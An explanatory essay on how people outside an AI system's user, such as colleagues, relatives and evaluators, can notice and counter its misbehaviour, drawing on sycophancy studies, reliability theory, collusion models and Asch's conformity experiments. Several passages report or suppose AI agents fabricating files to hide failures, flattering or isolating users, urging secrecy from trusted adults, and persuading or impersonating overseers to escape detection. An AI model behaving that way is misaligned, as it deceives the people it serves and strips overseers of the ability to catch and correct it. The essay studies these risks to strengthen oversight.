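# Trusted Human Allies in Detecting and Countering Misbehaving AI Systems

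## What a human ally is and how one can be compromised

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by people who can step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk. Companies that sell chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction) similarly ask their customers to check answers and approve actions, so the overseer is often the user. A human ally is a person other than the AI's user or operator who helps to notice, check or stop its misbehaviour. Examples include a co-worker who finds an AI's figures odd, a sister who thinks her brother's chatbot is bad for him, and a researcher from another organisation who tests the system.

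### Why the user may be a poor judge

The user mostly sees what the system puts on the screen, which limits their ability to notice misbehavior even though they set the task and read the replies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, and that agents control what they show of their work and how they show it. What they show can also be false. The paper cites experiments in which agents concealed a failure by fabricating files or by substituting another source for one they could not reach.

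Reliance makes this worse because users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention and, through disuse, lose the skills they would need to spot a fault. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. Some of their evidence is early, such as programmers' self-reports, but Lisanne Bainbridge described the same pattern for automation in general in 1983.

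The user may also be the person the system is influencing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people in the United States recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with either an AI model that tended to take their side or one that did not. Those with the flattering model ended up about 25% surer that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted that model more. Flattery was common in the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested on 2,000 online posts in which other readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Those models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

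User satisfaction is therefore a weak guide to whether anything is wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The paper lists both lead authors as affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users rated those with a marked potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions more favourably than average.

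Some of this influence affects users' relationships with the people who might object. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting the user's picture of reality were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised blocking them, which would leave a user who took the advice with one fewer ally. In a test for the broadcaster KQED, the journalist Morgan Sung got a role-play chatbot to approve of driving on drugs, and it then told her not to tell her parents or any other trusted adult. This single test shows that a chatbot can do this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

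### Misbehaviour without intent

An AI system misbehaves when it deceives or manipulates people or acts outside the authority they gave it, whatever the cause, which might be a design fault, a hacker, training that rewarded pleasing answers, or something that could fairly be called a plan. A single mistake, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for a battle, is not misbehaviour. It becomes misbehaviour when the system repeats it against the evidence, builds further advice on it or assures the user that nothing is wrong, leaving the user with the same false belief that a lie would have produced.

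Intent is best left out because nobody can observe it directly, and the reasoning an agent writes out may not reflect what drove its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues note. More importantly, much of the harm doesn't involve anything like a lie. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The risk usually came from emphatic agreement with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. They also judge by whether the person's beliefs end up inaccurate, not by what the system was trying to do.

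The drawback of this definition is its breadth. It covers both an agent that breaks into another company's computers and a chatbot that tells a lonely man he is a prophet. A method for catching one may be useless against the other, and we can infer very little about how common one is from how common the other is.

### Who the allies are and what they do

Allies differ in what they can see. A colleague works inside the organisation that builds or uses the AI and sees its results at work. A confidant is someone in the user's private life, such as a friend, relative or therapist. Confidants may never read the user's conversations with the AI, but they can notice that he sleeps less or has dropped his old friends. An outside evaluator belongs to another organisation and tests or investigates the AI. Evaluators often have more technical skill than the other allies, but they can usually examine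 only what someone gives them access to.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision, such as a doctor weighing an AI's diagnosis, from those who review it afterwards, such as an auditor reading the logs. The doctor can prevent a wrong decision, while the auditor can only correct one but is more detached from it. Colleagues may do either kind of oversight, and outside evaluators mostly review decisions afterwards.

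Whoever the ally is, somebody has to notice that something seems wrong, check whether it is, and act. These are different jobs. Suppose the bookkeeper of a small building firm uses an AI agent to match invoices with orders and pay them. The agent mistakes a timber merchant's payment reminders for new invoices and pays those too. Every month the bookkeeper asks the agent whether the accounts are in order, and it says they are, because it compares the payments with its own list of invoices, which includes the reminders.

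The site manager has never opened the accounting software, but he notices that the firm has doubled its spending on timber without receiving any more of it. He compares the bank statement with the signed delivery notes and calls the merchant, who confirms that the firm paid twice. If he had asked the agent, he would have got the same answer the bookkeeper got. He cannot switch the agent off, so he goes to the owner, who cuts off its access to the bank account and asks for a refund.

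*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change something, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The site manager had the knowledge but relied on the owner for the power. Many confidants have even less power, since an adult user can refuse to listen to them.

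People are tempted to skip the middle job. Timber might have gone up in price, which would have made the site manager's suspicion a false alarm, meaning a report of misbehaviour where the conduct was harmless. The opposite failure is a miss, where a check fails to report misbehaviour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that human intervention has its own risks, so good oversight includes leaving a working system alone. A colleague who demands a shutdown whenever a bill looks high will cost the firm money, and people will soon stop listening to him.

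### Five ways to compromise an ally

A compromised ally is one whose report other people can no longer rely on. This can happen in five ways, and the site manager can serve as an example of each.

- Someone impersonates the ally. The bookkeeper receives an email in the site manager's name, which he never wrote, saying that the merchant has confirmed every payment.
- The AI, or a person, persuades the ally of something false. The site manager asks the agent about the double payments, gets a fluent explanation about deposits and goes away satisfied.
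- Someone pressures or buys the ally. The owner, who has boasted to the bank about how much the agent saves, hints that the site manager's bonus depends on his keeping quiet.
- The ally depends on the AI for information. The site manager checks the payments against a summary of deliveries that the same agent wrote.
- The ally serves someone else's interest. The site manager's brother-in-law sells a rival program, and the site manager reports every hiccup as a disaster.

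The brother-in-law's case differs from bribery in that nobody has to approach the ally. It also shows that a compromised ally can raise false alarms as easily as miss real misbehavior. For formal oversight, *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats impersonation, bribery and coercion of overseers as threats to plan for, and includes AI agents among the possible impersonators. The paper analyzes what could happen and does not count actual cases.

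An ally who took money knows they have been compromised, but a persuaded ally doesn't, and a dependent one usually doesn't either. Because both are sincere, they will repeat their report under questioning and may well resent the questions.

Experiments suggest that people can be influenced by an AI without noticing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public controversies while an AI assistant suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's, and most of them noticed neither the slant nor its effect. Opinions shifted more than when people only read the same suggestions as fixed text, which is a concern for anyone who lets an AI help draft a report about that AI. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with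 19 writers, offers a plausible reason why people don't notice the influence. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, even where a suggestion had set its direction.

People are also poor at estimating how much an AI has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants reported that an accurate algorithm had swayed them more than a biased one, although the measured shifts were equal in size. An article in The Transmitter reports that people in experiments often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

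It is unclear whether warnings help. In the experiments with slanted suggestions, a warning made no difference, whether it came before or after the suggestions. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that, in medical decisions, people who read how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its bad recommendations and picked up less of its bias than people who read how often it was right. Warnings may work better when there is a definite mistake to look for than when the AI is nudging an opinion, but this is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

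All of these participants were using the AI themselves, so the findings apply most directly to an ally who consults the same system. Asking such an ally "has it influenced you?" is almost useless, and it would be better to ask what the ally looked at that the AI had not supplied. The site manager could cite his delivery notes in answer, but he would have nothing to cite if he had seen only the agent's summary.

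### Honesty and competence

Trusting an ally means trusting that they report what they believe and that their beliefs are likely to be right. Laux distinguishes problems of wrong incentives from problems of lacking competence, and either can occur without the other. For example, a mother who would never lie to her son may not know whether his chatbot is right about mixing two medicines. An auditor may find a fault in an AI system immediately but leave it out of the report because the company that made the system also awards the next contract.

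The remedies differ accordingly, and sometimes conflict. Training does not help with an ally who has taken a bribe, nor does a declaration of interests help with one who has believed a false explanation. Laux suggests rotating auditors so that they do not grow too close to the firms they examine, but concedes that they then lose experience they need to audit well.

Competence here has to mean competence in the case at hand. A professor of accounting who works from the agent's own summary has the skill but lacks the facts. Persuasion and dependence therefore count as failures of competence, however able the person is. Impersonation is a failure of neither honesty nor competence, since the real site manager may have both but the report did not come from him.

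A friend's affection does not answer either question. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Flattering replies distorted judgement to a similar degree in both groups. An AI wrote all the replies, so this is only indirect evidence about real friends, but it suggests that a friend who agrees with everything would be little use as a check.

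### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theory to calculate how much a second checker adds to the first, but they have to assume a value for independence, the degree to which the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Laboratory experiments can establish cause because they assign participants to treatments at random, but they are short and very different from ordinary life. In the quarrel study by Cheng and colleagues, each participant talked with the AI for eight turns, without a friend present.

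Incident reports, such as those about AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, involve real outsiders and real consequences, but they exist only where somebody noticed a problem, so they cannot show how much went unnoticed. Chat logs cover a very large number of conversations but little of what happens outside them. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, and mostly measured the potential for harm. If a user's sister telephoned that evening and talked the user out of it, the log would not show it. Users and their families can describe what happened outside the chat, but these accounts come only from people who chose to speak, and who already know how the events they are recalling turned out.

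Audit trials give evaluators a system with a known fault and count how often they find it, though a planted fault may not resemble one that arose by itself. Tests of an ally's own trustworthiness will miss a persuaded ally if they look only for lies or a false identity, since that person is who they claim to be and believes what they say.

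## Theory: how much a second person adds, and what removes the gain

### Independent checkers and common causes

Suppose each person watching an AI system has a 30% chance of missing its misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, two people will both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and three will all miss it 2.7% of the time. The second person therefore contributes most of the gain, lowering the chance of a miss by 21 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the third. In general, n independent checkers who each miss with probability p will all miss with probability pⁿ.

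This calculation assumes that one person noticing is enough, which is true only if that person speaks up and somebody acts. It also assumes that each person's chance of noticing is independent of the others', which is often false. Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A power station may have three pumps in case one breaks, but a flood in the pump room stops all three. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such a shared cause can undo the benefit of redundancy (having spare parts or people for the same job). They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem and date its first guideline on modelling these failures to 1975.

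The simplest way to allow for a common cause is the beta-factor model. It divides each checker's misses into a share β that comes from the common cause and a remainder that is the checker's own. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, gives the main simplification, which is that every component fails whenever the common cause occurs. The chance that all n checkers miss is then approximately

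βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the common cause contributes 0.06 and the checkers' own misses contribute 0.24³, or about 0.014. The chance that all three people miss is therefore about 7%, nearly three times the figure for independent checkers. Adding people reduces only the contribution from their own misses, so the total never falls below 6%.

| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.2 | At least one false alarm, if each has a 5% chance |
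|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 6.0% | 40.1% |

Three independent checkers therefore do better than any number of checkers with a β of 0.2. Weakening the common cause also helps more than adding checkers. Halving β lowers the figure for three checkers to 5%, while adding seven more checkers instead lowers it only to 6%.

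The value of 0.2 is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured β for colleagues or relatives who watch an AI system. The model is too pessimistic when a common cause affects only some of the people. It can also be too optimistic, because some misbehaviour is harder for everyone to see. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of missing an easy case and a 50% chance of missing a hard one, and half of all cases are hard. Each person still misses 30% on average, but three people will all miss 6.3% of cases even if they have never met and share no source of information.

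For human allies, the most obvious common cause is a summary that the AI wrote. If the bookkeeper, the site manager and the owner of the building firm all rely on the agent's list of deliveries, none of them will find the double payments, however carefully they read. The same assistant can also mislead several people without a shared document, by giving each of them the same wrong explanation in private. With a common employer, two colleagues may both notice the fault but keep quiet because the same manager decides their bonuses.

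β also depends on what has gone wrong. It is close to 1 for anything that the shared summary leaves out and may be close to 0 for a fault that shows up in the bank statement. A group of allies can be a good check on one kind of misbehaviour and useless for another.

### Two people who consult two chatbots

Two people might try to stay independent by asking different AI assistants, but research on the language models behind such assistants suggests that this helps less than one would expect.

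*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A different brand name is therefore poor evidence that a second assistant is independent of the first.

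These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong at once. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the latter by asking models to pick the better of two responses, using pairs with a known right answer. Their main group of ten judges consisted of five small models, each used with two different prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors always coincide.

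A standard formula, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), gives the number of independent judges equivalent to n judges whose average correlation is ρ. With ρ at 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the result stays below five however many similar judges are added. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number describes how much statistical information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

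The most capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation implies a second model is also wrong about 60% of the time when the first is wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Errors were about as similar across companies as among three Gemini models from Google. Adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by the small models, changed little, so difficulty doesn't appear to explain the shared errors.

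An independent checker can still be wrong too often to help. Mixing strong and weak models added independent information, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, but it did not always improve the result. On one dataset, a vote of six strong and five weak models was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On another, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

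A majority can also outvote the models that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%). On some questions, a second opinion from another model adds nothing. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 questions about writing systems.

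Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the two made many of the same mistakes. It tested only two decision models, so the result may not hold for others.

People may be more independent of each other than models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. This comparison is rough. The human range comes from earlier research, and surprising outcomes raise the correlation in any group by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

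None of these figures is for pairs of people who each consult an AI assistant, so what they imply for two allies depends on how the allies use their assistants. If both pass on the reply, their agreement is worth roughly as much as agreement between the two models, which is often little more than one opinion. If one of them reads the bank statement instead, the correlation between models hardly matters. The tests also covered only ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers, so they do not show whether a second model would accept the first model's false account of its own conduct. There is some reason to worry that it would, because when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself by marking shared mistakes as correct.

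### The price in false alarms

More checkers also produce more false alarms. If each of n allies independently raises a false alarm in a fraction f of harmless cases, at least one of them will do so in a fraction 1−(1−f)ⁿ of those cases. For f = 0.05, this is 14% with three people and 40% with ten. The share of all alarms that are false also depends on how often the AI misbehaves.

The owner of the building firm could wait until two out of three people agree. If their errors are independent, this cuts false alarms to 0.7%. But the group misses 22% of real misbehaviour, compared with 30% for one person, so most of the improvement in detection from adding the second and third person is lost.

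It seems better to let a single alarm trigger a check but to require more evidence before shutting anything down. Checking the site manager's suspicion about the timber took the firm one phone call to the merchant, and a false alarm would have wasted only that call. Alarms can also share a cause. One rumour about an AI product can make three relatives worry at once, and their three warnings would then contain little more information than one.

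### Why extra guards may reduce security

So far we have assumed that each checker works as well in a group as alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make those sites less secure through shared failures, shirking and overconfidence.

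His example of a common failure is an aircraft engine. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but more likely that one of them catches fire and brings down the plane. Similarly, an extra guard may work for the attackers. If each ally has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of three is compromised is 14%, by the same formula as for false alarms.

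How much harm a compromised ally can do depends on what one ally can do alone. If any one ally can raise the alarm, a bribed ally can only stay silent, and the others can still speak up. But if any one ally can clear the AI, for example by signing a form saying it has been checked, a single compromised ally is enough to let the misbehaviour through.

Shirking means that people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes a pilot who had to confirm another pilot's identification of two helicopters. He could not see them clearly and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them. Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis probe, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down,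 although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less careful. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the reviews with fewer people to check.

Overconfidence leads the people whom the guards protect to take more risks because they feel safer. For example, a bookkeeper who knows that the site manager also watches the payments might let the agent pay larger invoices without her approval.

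The main reply to Sagan is that these effects may be real but too small to cancel the benefit. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn instead let each extra guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's overall effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a reduction of 5%, it rises to almost 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

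The same test applies to the three checkers who each have a 30% chance of a miss. Shirking would have to raise each person's chance to 67%, a very large increase, before the three together did no better than one careful person. Less shirking would still remove some of the gain.

Bunn also argues that larger groups have advantages that Sagan left out. They have enough people to require that nobody does a critical task alone, and one turncoat among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) likewise says that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

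Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force that behaves as Sagan described. Adding guards backfired when infiltrators came in with them, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire. But the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, so it can show that they are consistent with one another but not how strong they are. Bunn noted that there was no public data on their strength and suggested measuring it in mock-attack exercises designed by people outside the guard force.

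An obvious remedy for shirking among allies is to give each person a different thing to check and to ask what they saw themselves. Asking the second pilot what he saw would have revealed that he had not identified the helicopters.

### Paying for silence

An ally who notices misbehaviour may still have a reason to hide it. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with three members: a principal who owns it, an agent (here a person) who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor either finds hard evidence about the agent or finds nothing, and he can hide evidence but not forge it. If the evidence would harm the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor anything up to the size of that harm to hide it. The principal can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe.

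Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a company's AI system deceives customers, and reporting it would cost the company a £100,000 contract. An evaluator on a flat fee earns the same whether or not he reports the fault, so he would gain from even a small bribe to stay silent. A £100,000 reward for proven faults would remove the temptation. In practice a smaller reward might be enough, because secret payments are awkward to make. If only 60 pence of each pound reaches the evaluator, the reward need only be £60,000. A 20% chance that a later check exposes him and costs him £200,000 in future work is an expected loss of £40,000, which reduces the necessary reward by the same amount.

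A second evaluator makes bribery more expensive if both evaluators have the evidence and either can report it, because the company then has to bribe both. If each would earn £60,000 for reporting, the company must pay at least £120,000 to silence them, which is more than the contract is worth. This protection disappears if both work for the same firm and their manager can order them to drop the matter. It therefore matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, and a trial of auditors in Gujarat later tested this.

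A supervisor can be bribed to stop looking for evidence, as well as to hide what he has found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include bribes to stop looking. A supervisor who takes such a bribe has no evidence to hand over, and a reward for evidence may not tempt him to find some. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if checking is cheap and likely to turn something up.

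Rewards can also encourage false accusations, a problem that Tirole's assumption leaves out. Real people can exaggerate or invent faults, and paying for every accusation would give them a reason to. It is safer to pay only for evidence that someone else can verify.

Many organisations rely on loyalty instead. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers against assuming that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. In one of its cases, a man's chief guard assassinated him in 2011 after working with the family for seven years.

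An AI system can weaken Tirole's remedy because it can persuade as well as bribe. The supervisor in Tirole's model knows what he has found and only decides whether to take a bribe to hide it. An AI might convince an ally that there is nothing to report. Suppose the ally thinks there is a probability q that the misbehaviour is real. A correct report is worth R to him, and a mistaken one does him harm worth C through embarrassment and lost goodwill. Reporting is then worth qR − (1−q)C to him. If R is £100 and C is £50, an ally who is 90% sure values reporting at £85, so a bribe would have to be at least that large. If a fluent explanation from the AI lowers q to 30%, the value falls to −£5, and the ally stays silent without a bribe.

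A larger reward could still get this ally to report, because he has some doubt left. It would have no effect on an ally whose q had fallen to zero, and it would encourage other people to report on weak evidence. Persuasion also leaves no payment for an investigator to trace. So it would help if allies wrote down what they had seen, and gave the record to someone else, before asking the AI for an explanation. The AI could still talk the site manager out of his suspicion afterwards, but the owner would have copies of the delivery notes.

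### Reaching agreement when some participants lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines how honest participants can agree when others lie. Its example is a group of generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if their commander is loyal, they must follow the plan he ordered. Traitors can say anything, including different things to different people.

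With three generals, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases.

A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander ordered and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same conclusion. In general, tolerating f liars takes at least 3f+1 participants, or seven for two liars and ten for three.

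Lamport and colleagues showed that a solution exists for any number of traitors if messages are written and nobody can forge them. When the bookkeeper received a forged email in the site manager's name, the owner would have heard one account from the bookkeeper and another from the site manager, and would not have known whom to believe. A reliable signature would have exposed the forgery, but it would not have helped if the agent had persuaded the site manager, because he would have signed the false statement himself.

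The analogy with people fails, so 3f+1 is not a sensible target for how many allies to recruit. The result guarantees agreement, but people can agree on something false. Three relatives who have read the same AI-written summary may agree immediately, even if it is wrong. People can also check facts outside the messages they exchange. The owner can telephone the timber merchant, and one honest person with a bank statement can settle a question that voting could not.

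The requirement is also high because a liar can tell each listener a different story. If everyone meets in one room and hears the same statements, 2f+1 people are enough for the honest ones to win a vote, as long as they have all seen the same facts. A persuaded ally is easier to deal with than a traitor in this respect, because a sincere person will usually tell everyone the same thing.

Most importantly, the group has to know in advance the largest number of liars it might contain. That may be reasonable for computers that fail independently, but an AI system that talks to every member could mislead them all with the same explanation, leaving no honest majority however large the group.

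## Conformity experiments: the effect of one dissenting voice

Someone who notices that an AI system is misbehaving may keep quiet, especially if everyone else seems happy with the system. The formula for several checkers doesn't account for this. An ally can help such a person by disagreeing with the others too, even without discovering anything new. The best-known evidence for this comes from conformity experiments that the American psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s.

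### The line experiment

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch describes seating seven to nine male college students in a classroom and showing them two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three. The students had to say aloud, in seating order, which of the three lines was as long as the single one. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously chose a line that was wrong by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student didn't know this and sat next to last, so he heard nearly all the others' answers before giving his own.

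Asch tested 123 students in this way at three colleges, and they answered incorrectly on 36.8% of those rounds. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) also had a comparison group of 37 students write down their answers privately, and only 0.7% of their answers were wrong. The students under pressure varied widely, with 29 of the 123 never giving a wrong answer and six giving one every time.

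Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those who gave in had decided they must be wrong, and others did not want to spoil his results. Many suspected that the rest of the group were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. All those who gave in underestimated how often they had done so. Similarly, people who write with a slanted AI assistant fail to notice its effect on their opinions.

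A few opponents are enough to produce most of this pressure. Students were wrong 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two, and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities made little difference, and 15 opponents had no more effect than three. Outside the laboratory, two can be enough to unsettle someone, as when a student doubted himself after two online accounts contradicted him. Finding three people to lie in unison takes some effort, but an AI system can produce three speakers with almost none.

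An article in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that 63.2% of the answers defied the majority, so the experiment is arguably better evidence of independence than of conformity. Asch also wrote in 1956 that most answers were independent. For the question of allies, the size of the 36.8% conformity rate matters less than how much it changes when the student has someone on his side.

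### What a partner changes

Asch tried several kinds of partner. The truthful partner was either a second student who knew nothing of the plan or a confederate (someone secretly working for the experimenter) who always answered correctly. Other confederates disagreed with the majority but gave a different wrong answer. In two further versions, a truthful partner either left the room or joined the majority after six rounds.

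| The student's situation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Answering privately, with no majority | 0.7% |
| Alone against a unanimous majority | 36.8% |
| With a truthful partner | a quarter as many as against a unanimous majority |
| With a dissenter who is wrong, but less wrong than the majority | majority's effect falls by about a third |
| With a dissenter who is more wrong than the majority | 9% |
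| After a truthful partner has left the room | more than before he left, but fewer than after a desertion |
| After a truthful partner has joined the majority | about as many as against a unanimous majority |

Students with a truthful partner felt warmly towards him and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had held out. One supporter helped students resist the majority nearly as much as several did. In another version, everyone else in the group began by answering correctly, then switched to the wrong answer one by one. The student almost always remained independent until the last of them had switched.

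The most informative cases are those in which the dissenter was also wrong, because a wrong answer gave the student no reason to think his own was right. Yet the dissenter who chose the worst line on the card brought errors down to 9%, about as low as a truthful partner did. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports a similar result from the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine in 1968. The student seems to need somebody else to break the unanimity.

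The milder dissenter helped less, and students who still went wrong mostly made mild errors like his. He had given them a middle option between what they saw and what the majority said. A compromised ally could do the same. If the bookkeeper at the building firm suspects that the agent is paying for timber twice, and the site manager tells her that it has probably just rounded some figures, she may accept that explanation, though she would be less likely to accept an obviously absurd one.

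In 1971 Allen and Levine tested a supporter who wore thick glasses and complained that he could not see the lines very well, according to Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter. Conformity still fell. The chapter does not give the size of the drop, so it is unclear how much his poor eyesight weakened the effect of his support. But the result suggests that some of the benefit of an ally does not depend on competence. A sister who knows nothing about software may make it easier for her brother to say that his chatbot is behaving oddly, although her agreement is little evidence that it is.

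### An ally who changes sides

In the Asch variation closest to an ally becoming compromised midway, the partner deserted to the majority partway through. While he answered correctly, 18 of 27 students resisted the majority completely. Once he joined it, the students' errors rose abruptly to about the level of students who had never had a partner. Asch had expected resisting together to strengthen them, and was surprised that it did not.

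Asch suspected that the partner's switch to the majority had itself undermined the students' independence, so he ran a version in which the partner left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Some of the benefit of having a partner remained after he had gone. The students lost his support in both versions, but only the partner who switched had also implied that he now thought they were wrong.

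Suppose the bookkeeper and the site manager both have doubts about the timber payments. The manager asks the agent about them, finds its explanation convincing and tells the bookkeeper that everything is fine. Asch's result suggests that she would then be about as likely to drop the matter as if he had never shared her doubts. If he had gone on holiday instead, she would probably have kept more of her doubt. An ally whom the agent has persuaded can therefore do more harm than an absent one, even though he is sincere.

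People also change their minds for good reasons, and the site manager might have found a second set of delivery notes. Asch's students could not tell the difference because nobody discussed the answers. But the bookkeeper can ask the site manager what he has looked at since they last spoke, and compare his new account with any notes he made of his original reasons.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) suggests that people can also be swayed when an AI ally gives way. In the experiment, participants talked with an AI persuader alongside an AI companion. When the companion gave in to the persuader, participants tended to do the same. This is worrying because such a change of mind would be easy to stage. A fake account could join a discussion, share a user's doubts about an AI system for a while, and then announce that it had been mistaken.

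### How far the results carry over

One objection to Asch's experiments is that the task was trivial and the pressure artificial. People rarely argue about the length of lines outside a laboratory, and the students lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. They were also all white American men aged 17 to 25. Some gave in to please the experimenter rather than because they had lost confidence in what they saw.

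People might behave differently among friends, whom they have to face again. At one of the three colleges in Asch's study, the confederates were often acquaintances of the student being tested and sometimes his friends. The error rate there was 33.4%, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. The colleges also differed in other ways, such as social class and how much they encouraged independence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of friendship.

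The implications of the task's easiness are less clear. Asch found that a few students still gave in when the lines differed by seven inches. If some people doubt their own eyes over such a plain difference, they might doubt themselves even more over a set of accounts, where the agent could easily know something they do not. But giving way is often sensible when a question is hard and other people may be better informed. People might therefore suppress a justified doubt about an AI system more or less often than 36.8% of the time, so the figure should not be used as an estimate of that rate.

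Raising the stakes is difficult in an experiment. *Conformity*, by the open-science group FORRT, describes a 2023 replication in which Franzen and Mader randomly divided 210 people into two groups and paid one group a Swiss franc for each correct answer. There were ten line-judgement tasks, so nobody could earn more than ten francs by resisting the majority. An employee who would annoy her manager by questioning his favourite software has much more at stake.

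Later research explains more about when the pressure to conform is strong. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished normative influence, where people go along to win approval or avoid ridicule, from informational influence, where they take what others say as evidence. They predicted that normative influence would weaken when nobody could identify a person's answer. In *Group Size and Conformity*, a meta-analysis of 125 Asch-type studies, Bond (2005) similarly argues that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face with the majority. He also doubts that a single curve can relate a majority's size to its effect, so Asch's finding that a majority of three is enough may not hold in general.

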